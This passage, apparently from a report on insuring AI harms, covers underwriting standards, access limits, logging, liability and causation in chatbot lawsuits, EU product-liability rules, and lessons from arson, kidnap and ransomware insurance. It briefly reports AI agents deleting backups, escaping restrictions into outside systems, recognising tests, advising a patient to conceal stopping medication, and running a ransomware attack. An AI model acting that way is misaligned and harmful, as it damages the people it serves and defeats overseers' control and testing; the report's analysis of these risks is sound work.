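AIUC-1 suits insurers best, since AIUC, an insurance start-up, wrote it with underwriting in mind. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes it as modelled partly on SOC 2, a common audit of companies' security controls, and partly on Moody's credit ratings. The standard still falls well short of the boiler code, because it does not define "AI agent", AIUC accredits the auditors itself, and companies can meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

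No published study seems to show that companies following any of these six documents have fewer losses. AIUC could eventually produce one, because it sees both test results and claims. But it would need a comparison group, and if it insures only certified agents, it can't tell from its own claims whether certification reduces losses. It might do better to introduce each new requirement to some customers a few months before the rest and compare the two groups' claims.

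### Where practice is settling

Individual precautions are better developed than the frameworks. The most developed is limiting what an agent can access. Security engineers have long followed a rule called least privilege, under which each user gets only the access a task needs. For an agent that writes software, this means restricting which files it can open, which networks it can use and which tools it can run. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI agents and expects to publish the result in late 2026 or 2027, according to *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

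An insurer can turn this into a condition that takes minutes to check, such as barring agents from holding any password that can delete backups. That rule would probably have saved PocketOS's backups, whatever was wrong with the agent's reasoning. The same article reports that attacks on agents succeeded 57% of the time in one set of tests, and 80% when testers made 25 attempts. A code could specify the number of attempts, as the boiler code specified the test pressure.

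Protecting a model's weights from theft is mostly ordinary computer security. RAND, an American research organisation, has described five levels of protection, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable states. Developers can calculate the effect of some protections. For example, if the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave the computers that hold them, copying them all out takes 100 days, which gives the developer time to notice. A thief could shorten that time by compressing the file, so the developer would want a margin.

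Logging is simpler still. An insurer could require a log, which the agent can't alter, of every action the agent took, what permissions it had and what a person approved. Although the log wouldn't prevent the first loss, it would let claims staff learn which safeguards had been in place, which cyber insurers often couldn't do.

No comparable method exists for ensuring that a highly capable model pursues the aims its developer intended. Developers train models to follow instructions and then test whether they do, but they have nothing to measure that is equivalent to a boiler's plate thickness. A model may do well on a test because the training worked or because it recognised the test. Schwarcz and Wolff saw little consensus in 2025 on how to make many kinds of AI safer, beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming, and that is still a fair description of the state of this problem.

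An insurer might deal with the gap as the boiler code dealt with hidden cracks. It could assume that a model's aims may be wrong and require restrictions that limit the damage. This is sensible, but it will work better for a shop's customer-service agent than for a frontier model, which, unlike a cracked plate, can look for ways around the restrictions. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems and the Medicare website had already got past restrictions.

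### Must insurers wait for proof?

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers who don't know which safeguards work may require the wrong ones, such as symbolic measures that help a company in court without making its product safer. CSIS, a think tank, says nobody would want to sell fire insurance in a world where nobody knew whether wood burns more easily than brick.

The history of the boiler code partly supports them. The committee told ASME that it had avoided "departing too widely from present practice", so it was largely writing down what good builders already did. But insurers sold policies before they had that knowledge. Hartford insured boilers for 22 years before it had its standards, and New York's fire insurers were covering wired buildings while Edison was still telling them that nothing could go wrong. The fire insurers' 50% margin was probably a rule of thumb, but it was reasonable,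 and they could correct it as fires occurred.

Trout and AIUC's two founders argue the opposite in an opinion article. They point out that insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories and for the institute that crash-tests cars, and argue that insurers could do the same for AI. All three have a commercial interest in this. They also credit the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but it opened only in 1959, when the rate had already fallen by roughly three-quarters from its level in the early 1920s. Still, insurers did fund both organizations before anyone had proved what their tests would find.

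Whether insurers could repeat this depends on the hazard. A laboratory could run the same agent thousands of times with and without a restriction and count how often it destroys data. Insurers could then check the results against claims. This needn't be expensive. AIUC had raised only $15 million when it issued its first policy, and by then it had written a standard and tested a customer's agents against it. The same money would do much less for the problem of a model's aims, because frontier developers already pay for that research and have far better access to the models. An insurer also couldn't correct a bad guess from experience if the first serious failure were a catastrophe.

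Insurers also need a reason to pay for finding out how to prevent losses. In 1881 they already covered the mills that were putting in electric light, so every electrical fire there cost them money. Many insurers are in a similar position now, because their older policies cover AI losses without mentioning them. But CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. An insurer that uses such an exclusion no longer pays when an AI agent deletes a customer's database, so it gains little by learning how to prevent such deletions.

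## Can a harm be traced to the developer, the deployer or the user?

An insurer gains from preventing a loss only if it would otherwise have to pay for it. With boilers and mills, it was usually clear that the insurer would have to pay. Fire policies covered the owner's own building, and boiler policies mainly covered the owner's own property. The company that inspected a boiler also paid for the damage if the boiler failed. An insurer might suspect fraud, but it didn't need a court to decide whose carelessness had caused the damage before it paid.

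Much of the harm people fear from AI falls on someone other than the policyholder. A liability insurer pays for that harm only if the victim discovers it, sues the right company, and either wins or has a strong enough case to get a settlement. Suppose an AI agent would do $1 million of damage to strangers in a year, and a $300,000 precaution would prevent it. An insurer covering the strangers' property would want the precaution. But if victims recover only a fifth of their losses through lawsuits, the precaution would save the agent's liability insurer only $200,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it.

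AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that HSB, which began as Hartford Steam Boiler, started selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. In one of HSB's examples, a chatbot's instructions for installing an appliance lead to water damage. If the water ruins a customer's kitchen, HSB owes money only if the business is legally responsible for the damage.

### What a victim has to prove

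Suppose a developer trains a model, a deployer builds it into an agent that manages databases, and a warehouse operator uses the agent. The operator also keeps stock records for a retailer. A warehouse manager tells the agent to clear out old records to free up space. The agent finds a password that the deployer left accessible to it and deletes the retailer's live records. The retailer loses $2 million.

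The retailer first has to prove factual causation, which usually means showing that the loss would not have happened but for something the defendant did. The conduct of all three companies may meet this test. A better model might have asked which records the manager meant, a login with fewer permissions would have blocked the command, and a clearer instruction might have avoided the mistake.

Because a model can respond differently to the same instruction, the answer may be a probability. If a safeguard never causes a deletion that would not otherwise have happened, then

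chance that the safeguard would have prevented the loss = 1 − (failure rate with it ÷ failure rate without it)

Suppose the agent makes this mistake in 4% of replays, and extra training by the developer would have cut that to 1%, preventing three accidents in four. Civil courts generally decide on what is more likely than not, so the retailer should win on this point. If the training would have cut the rate only to 3%, it would have prevented one accident in four, and the retailer should lose.

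Over 100 such accidents, the developer in the first case pays for all 100 losses, although the training would have prevented only 75. In the second case, the developer pays nothing, although it could have prevented 25 losses worth $50 million. An insurer that judges safeguards by court awards would overrate the stronger safeguard and underrate the weaker one.

The retailer must also prove legal causation, which American lawyers often call proximate causation. This means the loss must be close enough to the defendant's conduct for the law to hold the defendant responsible, and courts mostly decide that by asking what was foreseeable. Lost data is a foreseeable result of leaving an agent a password that can delete data. The connection would be weaker if the retailer also ran a pharmacy and a patient took the wrong pills because the stock records were gone. Another person's deliberate act can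 break the connection altogether.

Besides showing causation, the retailer needs a legal ground for making the defendant pay. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes four grounds that American courts might apply to AI agents.

| Ground | What the retailer must show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company failed to take reasonable care, and that caused the loss | Nobody may know which precaution would have worked |
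| Product defect | The agent had an unsafe design or inadequate warnings | The agent may count as a service, not a product |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is highly dangerous even when everyone is careful | Courts would have to treat software like blasting with dynamite |
| Vicarious liability | The agent did something that would make an employer liable for an employee | Courts would have to extend the rule from people to software |

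Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Product liability is mostly not strict for design defects, despite its reputation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that an influential 1998 restatement of American law moved design defects to a test that weighs risk against usefulness. If a confirmation step before every deletion would cost customers $20,000 a year in lost time and prevent $80,000 of expected losses, leaving it out looks like both negligence and a design defect. If the step would cost $200,000, leaving it out probably looks like neither.

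The retailer's best case is against the deployer. Limiting passwords is an established precaution that would have stopped this deletion however the model reasoned, and an expert could quickly explain both points. The case against the warehouse depends on whether a sensible manager would have been more careful with the instruction. The case against the developer is the hardest to make, because the retailer would have to name a reasonable training method that would probably have prevented the mistake. Weil and colleagues expect this requirement to defeat many claims, since nobody has solved the underlying technical problems.

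An insurer is therefore likely to learn about a deployer's weak passwords before it learns about flaws in the developer's model. This is useful because deployers can fix passwords quickly. But if the model mishandles every deployer's data, the deployers' insurers will pay for the harm even though they can't retrain the model.

Vicarious liability would avoid much of this difficulty. It makes an employer liable if an employee did something wrongful while doing the employer's work, and the court doesn't have to determine how the employee's brain produced the mistake. If courts treated the agent like an employee of the warehouse, the retailer could win by showing that a human clerk who deleted live records would have been negligent.

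### Deaths after chatbot use

The most serious suits so far allege that chatbots contributed to suicides, and in these cases the developer usually runs the product itself. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy filed the first well-known one against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including a claim against Google as the maker of a component. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations.

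George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that once a chatbot is considered a product, a well-developed and sometimes highly punitive body of law applies to it. But a ruling at that stage decides only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. A settlement costs the defendants or their insurers money, but outsiders can't tell which feature of the chatbot they paid for.

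OpenAI faces many more of these suits. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a 3 February order of the Superior Court of California, brought twelve of them together and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. The families who requested the order argued that ChatGPT had defective features, including a memory that stored intimate details and a tendency to agree with whatever users felt. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died in April 2025, opposed it.

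OpenAI's reply to the Raines shows how causation will be disputed. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company argued that if anything caused Adam's death, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The company was disputing both kinds of causation: a teenager in distress might have died without the chatbot, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold others responsible for a suicide. The Raines answer with Adam's chat history, in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide about 1,300 times, according to his father in CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*.

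Other families try to rule out alternative causes. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family conflict. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they also say he raised suicide directly with ChatGPT 23 days before he died, and that it alerted nobody. Those 23 days matter as evidence because a warning at the start of that period might have let his parents get help. They would still have to show that a warning probably would have saved him.

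Medical evidence can make factual causation easier to prove. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her seizure medicine. Her parents claim that ChatGPT wrote a plan that cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days, and told her not to mention it before a doctor's appointment. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that, according to the complaint, the drug level in her body was a fifth of the lowest effective level. If that is right, an expert can connect the plan to the dose, the dose to the drug level, and the drug level to a higher risk of a fatal seizure. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI can still argue that following the plan was her choice.

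Sometimes the victim never used the chatbot. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop the federal suit. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) covers three other suits, over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. If courts accept the second argument, plaintiffs will have to rely much more on proving negligence.

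No jury seems to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused a death. Adam Raine's parents were still in litigation sixteen months after he died. The day after Wan died, OpenAI's consumer app stopped offering the model she had used. By the time a court decides what was wrong with that model, an insurer will be pricing cover for one several generations newer.

### False statements and unfair rejections

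Cause is easier to prove when a person can say what they read and what they did next. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after flying, and he kept a screenshot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia accepted that he had relied on the answer when he bought his tickets, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees.

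The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what appeared on its website, whether a person or a program had written it, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It didn't have to find out how the chatbot worked or who had made it. The case reached a final decision, but decisions by this kind of tribunal don't bind other courts, and the sum is too small to interest an insurer.

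Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over AI-written search summaries that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. In its complaint, Wolf River Electric (2025) tries to show, customer by customer, that the summaries caused it to lose customers. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had backed out because of what they found on Google.

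One Wolf River customer cancelled a contract worth $150,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). That is strong evidence that Google's AI caused the loss of one sale. But Wolf River says it lost $24.7 million in 2024, which would take about 165 cancellations of that size, and it later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. To prove much of that, it will probably have to compare its actual sales with the sales it expected, and Google can then blame the difference on interest rates or competitors. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline, so ten months of litigation had settled only which court would hear the case.

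ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money, but the journalist didn't believe or publish the claim. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* treats Walters's suit against OpenAI as one of the few to have provided answers about AI defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had suffered no loss and had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently.

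A Munich court held Google liable for false AI Overviews that linked two publishers to scams, according to Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. Google said that users could check the links, but the court decided that the summaries were Google's own statements, so the protection that search engines have did not apply. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* adds that the court thought the summaries would be pointless if users had to check them all. The court issued a temporary injunction, which didn't require the publishers to prove how much business they had lost. Google is challenging it, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

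*Mobley v. Workday* comes closer to the problem of the deleted stock records, because one company makes the software and others use it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them turned him down. He claims the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday answered that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, because they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

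Those rulings didn't decide whether the software had discriminated. If the case gets that far, the applicants can use statistics to show that it did. For example, if they showed that the software had passed 40% of younger applicants and 25% of equally qualified older ones, they wouldn't need to explain how it ranked anybody, which makes this sort of proof well suited to AI. It also links the harm to the vendor, whose insurer could act on one finding for thousands of employers.

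### When nobody can trace the harm

Some harms are hard to trace because the victim has no chat history and no account from the person who used the model. The victim of malware may not know that a model helped to write it. The developer may have the criminal's conversation in its records, but the victim doesn't know which developer to ask. If the criminal ran a downloadable model on his own computer, no developer has a record of the conversation.

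Causation would be hard to prove even if every victim knew that a model had helped the attacker. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without the model and 130 with it, and they now use it for all of them. The model causes 30 extra attacks, but each victim can show only a 23% chance (30 ÷ 130) that theirs was one of the extra ones. On a strict more-likely-than-not test, all 130 suits would fail, and the developer's insurer would face no successful claims for the 30 extra attacks each year.

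American courts have occasionally relaxed this rule. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by a pregnancy drug seek damages from its makers in proportion to each maker's market share, because the women couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. Those pills were essentially identical, but AI models differ greatly in how readily they help criminals, so dividing damages by market share would make a developer with strong safeguards pay for harm caused by its rivals' weak ones.

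Other harms are too thinly spread for individual victims to sue. If bad tax advice from a chatbot costs ten million people $2 each, the total is $20 million, but no victim would pay a lawyer to recover $2. Class actions help only where the victims can be identified and their losses are similar.

State governments can sue without first finding an injured person. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) points out that they did not wait for federal rules. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says the main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking and agents that commit computer crimes. Florida had already sued in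 June, so nine state courts will consider similar claims.

A state that proves deception doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But the result may be hard for an insurer to use, because liability policies often exclude fines and the developer may have to pay even a large penalty itself. There are exceptions, such as the insurer QBE, which AI Central reports will cover fines under the EU's AI Act if the customer can show that it complied with the Act's governance rules. The lawsuits may also push OpenAI to change its advertising sooner than its models, since the states mainly object to the gap between what it advertises and how the models behave.

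### Logs and replays

Better records would help most where the parties are known but dispute which of them was at fault. In the case of the deleted stock records, the warehouse has the manager's instruction, the deployer knows which passwords the agent could reach, and the developer knows which version of the model was running. A log that combined these would show whether the agent misread a clear instruction or obeyed a careless one.

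A tester could then replay the evening 1,000 times as it happened, then another 1,000 times with each change made separately. Suppose the agent deletes the live records in 40 of the original runs, in 10 with a clearer instruction, in 30 with a newer version of the model and in none with a restricted password. By the formula above, the probability that the change would have prevented the loss is 75% for the instruction, 25% for the newer model and 100% for the password. An insurer would know from these results which precaution to require, even if the case never reached court.

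Replaying an incident to find its cause requires the developer's help, because someone has to keep the old model and the exact settings. Replays work better for damage to a database than for harm to a person, because testers can restore a deleted file and try again but cannot repeat three months of a teenager's life with a different chatbot. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, as they did after cyberattacks. An insurer can discourage this by making logs a condition of cover, though it may hesitate if the logs are likely to help the other side in a lawsuit.

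### Europe's new rules on proof

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive changes that calculation. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, although the victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. Three of its rules make that easier:

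- If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the cause or both, as long as the victim shows that they are likely.

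The company can try to rebut each presumption, and a developer with careful logs is more likely to succeed. Developers therefore have the same reason to keep logs that nuclear plants have to measure their releases. But the disclosure rule covers only evidence the company has. A developer that never kept a log can't be penalised for failing to hand it over, so insurers would still need to require one.

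Under the Directive, a model built into someone else's product can also count as a component, so its developer may be liable alongside the company that sold the finished product. The victim can claim the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract to avoid liability. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue the importer. This partly answers Tran's concern that the responsibility of foreign developers is unsettled when a local company builds a medical chatbot on their models.

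The Directive's limits matter just as much for insurers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The Directive would help a claim like the Habibs' if the death had happened in Europe and involved a product that went on sale after the new rules began. The retailer, Wolf River and Mobley would get nothing from it. Each country has to write the Directive into its own law and can vary some of it, such as whether a company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

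In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the cases left out. It dealt with claims that depend on fault. If a company had breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, courts could have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, as Riedenstein reports. She also cites the insurer Mosaic, which told the Financial Times that AI seemed too much of a "black box" to establish liability. The directive was meant to address that problem, which insurers of business losses still face.

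### Making one party pay

Legislators could also decide in advance who pays, an approach called channelling. International nuclear treaties make the operator of a plant liable for an accident even if a supplier's faulty valve caused it. American law gets a similar result by having the operator's insurance cover its suppliers. Victims then have a single defendant, and the same group of insurers sees every loss.

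Tran considers channelling and pooled compensation for AI harms that cross borders, but doubts that rival governments would agree on them. Even within one country, somebody would have to choose which party is liable, and three companies share control of the warehouse's agent, whereas a nuclear plant is controlled by its operator. If the developer always paid, the deployer would have less reason to restrict passwords. If the deployer always paid, its insurer could require restricted passwords and steer it towards safer models, but the developer's only penalty would be losing some customers.

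For ordinary business losses, the deployer seems the better party to hold liable, provided it can recover money from a developer whose model was at fault. A compensation fund that all developers pay into would reach more victims, including those who can't identify which model harmed them. But if every developer paid the same rate regardless of risk, the fund would repeat the mistake of the flat-price funds for leaking fuel tanks.

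Companies can also divide the cost by contract. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. Hyperdimensional suggests that AI developers could offer more generous indemnities for routine uses than for risky ones, so a florist would get more protection than a hospital. This would work much like risk-based pricing, with the developer acting as the insurer.

In most software contracts, by contrast, the seller disclaims liability. Suppose the deployer has to pay the retailer $2 million, but its contract caps the developer's share at the $50,000 the deployer paid in fees. The developer's insurer then bears at most 2.5% of the loss, however bad the model was. An indemnity also only shifts liability from one company to another. The retailer had no contract with the deployer or the developer, so it still needs a court to establish that liability.

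The most direct way to avoid the courts is to insure the victim's own losses, as fire insurers did. If the retailer has insurance on its own data, its insurer pays for the deleted records whether or not anyone can explain the deletion. The insurer can then usually sue in the retailer's place, a right called subrogation. Weil and colleagues expect car insurers to use it against the makers of automated vehicles. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims can afford experts and replays that one retailer can't, and it may notice that many of the claims involve the same model. An ordinary cyber policy also pays the malware victim without anyone proving that a model helped. The victim's insurer can demand better defences from its customer, but it can't demand anything from the developer of a model it can't identify.

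## Can insurance built for accidents cover deliberate misuse?

Insurance can cover deliberate harm if the loss is accidental from the policyholder's side, a requirement lawyers call fortuity. This is why home insurance covers burglary, and why a company can claim on its cyber policy after criminals wreck its computers. Misuse of AI is therefore insurable in principle, as long as the policyholder isn't the one misusing it.

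American liability policies usually exclude harm "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". If sparks from the cotton mill burn the neighbour's warehouse, the mill owner's insurer pays, but it doesn't pay if she sets fire to the warehouse herself. An employer can still be covered when an employee commits a crime. In one case, a building company's employee had sexually abused a 13-year-old at a school where he was working. California's supreme court held in 2018 that the company's policy could cover a claim that it had hired and supervised him carelessly, because the abuse could be an accident from the company's point of view.

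The word "expected" is harder to apply than "intended". A supermarket knows that some customers will slip in its aisles every year, and its insurer still pays for the falls. Many courts ask whether the policyholder knew that a particular harm was practically certain. Under that test, a developer with 100 million users shouldn't lose its cover just because some of them are bound to commit fraud, but it might if its staff knew about a particular fraud ring and let the ring keep its account.

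### How fire insurers lived with arson

Fire insurers covered arson by strangers but refused to pay for arson by owners. An owner's temptation depends on how much a fire would earn her. If a mill's value falls from $100,000 to $60,000 but the owner's policy still pays $100,000, she gains $40,000 by burning it. If the policy pays only what the mill was worth on the day of the fire, she gains nothing. Insurers therefore tried to pay no more than a building's actual value. They also investigated suspicious fires, questioned owners under oath, offered rewards for convicting arsonists and lobbied for official fire investigators.

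Fire insurance survived even though arson continued. Most fires were still accidents, and an arsonist could usually burn only one building at a time. Ordinary precautions also worked against arson, since a sprinkler works on deliberate fires as well as accidental ones, unless the arsonist closes its valve first.

### What changes when someone means harm

Criminals look for companies with poor security, whereas fires start regardless of whether a mill has sprinklers. In the cyber insurance example, the 1,000 companies suffered 30 attacks a year, 25 of them on companies with only passwords. An insurer that required multi-factor authentication everywhere might expect the total to fall to ten, but it could be anywhere from ten to 30 if the same criminals still want 30 victims a year and find another way in. The insurer can't predict the total from the old claims, because criminals chose those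 victims when some companies had only passwords.

Trout describes a related problem in which a company that improves its security may make others more attractive targets. By contrast, Lojack, a transmitter used to track stolen cars, made other cars less attractive targets because thieves couldn't see which cars had one. A precaution that attackers can see may protect one policyholder partly by diverting attacks to another.

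Insurance can also attract crime. If kidnappers know that an insurer will pay, they may prefer insured victims and demand larger ransoms. Trout calls this third-party moral hazard, because the insurance changes a stranger's behaviour as well as the policyholder's. He cites anecdotal evidence that kidnapping fell in places that banned kidnap insurance.

### How Lloyd's keeps ransoms down

Kidnap insurers have found a way to limit that effect, as Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, describes in Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016). Insurers write or reinsure all kidnap insurance at the Lloyd's of London market, where about 20 firms, called syndicates, compete for the business. When an insured person is kidnapped, the policy provides an experienced consultant who checks that the kidnappers hold a living hostage, advises on bargaining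 and reassures the family when threats arrive. Crisis responders also manage the ransom delivery.

The consultants bargain slowly on purpose. In Somalia, a few very large ransoms set off a boom in piracy that ended only after a costly military intervention. Shortland (2017) argues in *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* that such booms also undermine the insurance market, so insurers have to control ransoms to stay in business.

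But each syndicate has a reason to cheat. Suppose one could end a case a month early, and save $80,000 in consultants' fees and lost work, by adding $50,000 to the ransom. The larger ransom encourages new kidnappings that will cost the whole market $400,000. If the 20 syndicates are the same size, the one that overpaid bears only $20,000 of that cost and comes out $10,000 ahead, while the others lose $380,000.

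A contract between the syndicates wouldn't prevent overpayment, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove in court that one was too high. Lloyd's can instead exclude a syndicate that breaks the agreed procedure. An excluded syndicate would struggle to sell ransom insurance elsewhere, since outsiders lack the confidential information needed to price it.

Shortland reports that about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnapping come home safely, mostly for ransoms of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. This is good evidence that insurers' consultants know how to recover hostages, but weaker evidence that insurance reduces kidnapping, because there is no comparison with places where nobody sells kidnap insurance. She does compare these cases with terrorist kidnappings, where the law keeps insurers out and governments face pressure to pay. Those ransoms can run to millions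 of dollars and lead to more kidnappings. The contrast supports her argument, though terrorists also make political demands that no insurance consultant could settle.

### Why ransomware was harder to contain

Ransomware insurers had the same reason to keep ransoms low but didn't control them nearly as well. In May 2021, criminals who had used the password to an unused employee account to get into the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline demanded a ransom. Colonial, which had a $15 million cyber policy, shut down its pipeline and paid $4.4 million. If the shutdown cost even $1 million a day, five more days of bargaining would have cost more than the ransom, so paying quickly made sense for both the company and its insurer. Paying also encouraged the criminals, but much of the cost of that fell on later victims.

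In *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, Shortland and two colleagues compared kidnap and cyber insurance, drawing on a workshop with 25 underwriters, brokers, negotiators and other specialists. They found that cyber insurers had not agreed on minimum security standards or on how to negotiate, and that competition had kept these insurers from putting the common good first. Trout says insurers later began requiring several of the same protections, so the finding about standards is partly out of date. The workshop participants didn't think cyber insurers could simply copy kidnap insurers' methods. RUSI notes that kidnap insurance has existed since the 1930s and went through similar trouble before its methods matured.

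Nobody will negotiate again with kidnappers who kill their hostages. But when a victim pays hackers to delete stolen data, nobody can check whether they kept a copy. Some hackers also have protection from a government. In King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware*, Shortland says that Russia treats them like internet start-ups, and that insurers paid the early, small ransoms without question.

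It is less certain that insurance led criminals to choose particular victims. SecurityWeek reports that a later RUSI study found hackers using stolen insurance policies to demand higher ransoms, but concluded that people had overstated how often hackers chose victims because they were insured. Third-party moral hazard therefore seems to have raised some ransoms more than it affected who was attacked.

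Governments can try to stop ransom payments altogether. RUSI's *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* describes a British proposal to ban public bodies and regulated operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The ban should discourage attackers who want money, if they believe victims will obey it.

Negotiating with an attacker cannot always reduce the loss. In July 2026, the security firm Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish without a person directing it. According to Artzt and deVadoss in *Agentic AI and the law*, the agent took more than 600 actions, encrypted a database and then destroyed it. It also discarded the encryption key, so no payment could have recovered the data. But the agent got in through a flaw that already had a fix and passwords that nobody had changed, so an insurer that insisted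 on ordinary precautions could have prevented the loss.

### When the attacker is a government

Insurers have long excluded war damage, even for policyholders who had no part in the war, because war can damage many policyholders' property at once. The NotPetya attack of 2017 tested whether that exclusion also applied to cyberattacks. The malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to the drug company Merck and disabled about 40,000 of its computers. The American government blamed Russia's military. Several of Merck's property insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

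A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court decided that the war exclusion required some connection with military action, and that an attack through a commercial accounting program had none. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. The insurers had known for years that states attacked computers, but had kept an exclusion written for conventional warfare.

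In August 2022 Lloyd's told its syndicates that standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 had to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. The policies must also exclude losses from war and explain how the insurer and the customer will decide whether a state was responsible.

Under these rules, a policy can still pay if a foreign intelligence service uses an AI model to steal one law firm's files. It won't pay if the service uses the model to shut down a country's banks, even though that attack is just as accidental from each bank's point of view. An insurer with this exclusion saves no money by preventing the worst state attacks, but it still has some reason to require good security because the same precautions help against ordinary criminals.

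### When a user commits a crime with the model

When a company's carelessness lets someone else commit a deliberate crime, the company is often not legally responsible for the harm, so its liability insurer pays nothing. The exception is a company that had a duty to guard against that kind of crime. In 1970, a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord responsible for an intruder's attack on a tenant in a shared hallway. The landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building and had let its security decline.

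A company doesn't usually count as helping criminals just because it knows in general that some of its customers are criminals. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul. The group had used their services much as anyone else could. The case was about knowingly helping terrorists, so it doesn't settle when an AI developer is negligent, but it shows that courts can be reluctant to hold a widely used service responsible for what its worst users do.

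A fraud victim would have a weak case against a model's developer if the swindler had used the model only to correct the grammar in a letter. A victim would have a stronger case if the developer's monitoring had flagged an account six times for writing break-in software and staff had left it open, because the developer would look more like the landlord. Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon because they foresee that misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But most of the harm from such a weapon, like that from a nuclear accident, could lie above the policy limit, where the insurer has no money at stake.

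Evidence that helps a victim sue the developer can also put the developer's cover at risk. If a developer ignored six warnings, for example, that suggests negligence, but the insurer may argue that it also shows the developer expected the harm. A developer that fears this argument has a reason to monitor less. An insurer could reduce that fear by promising that a warning will never void the cover if staff act on it within, say, 24 hours.

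An insurer could also charge lower premiums to developers whose monitoring catches criminals sooner. Suppose a fraud ring steals $10,000 a day with a model's help, and better monitoring closes its account after three days instead of 30. If the developer would have been liable for all the losses, its insurer saves $270,000. But if the ring replaces 80% of its income by moving to a rival's model, the public saves only $54,000. The insurer would overestimate how much the monitoring helped the public, although the monitoring would still be worth having.

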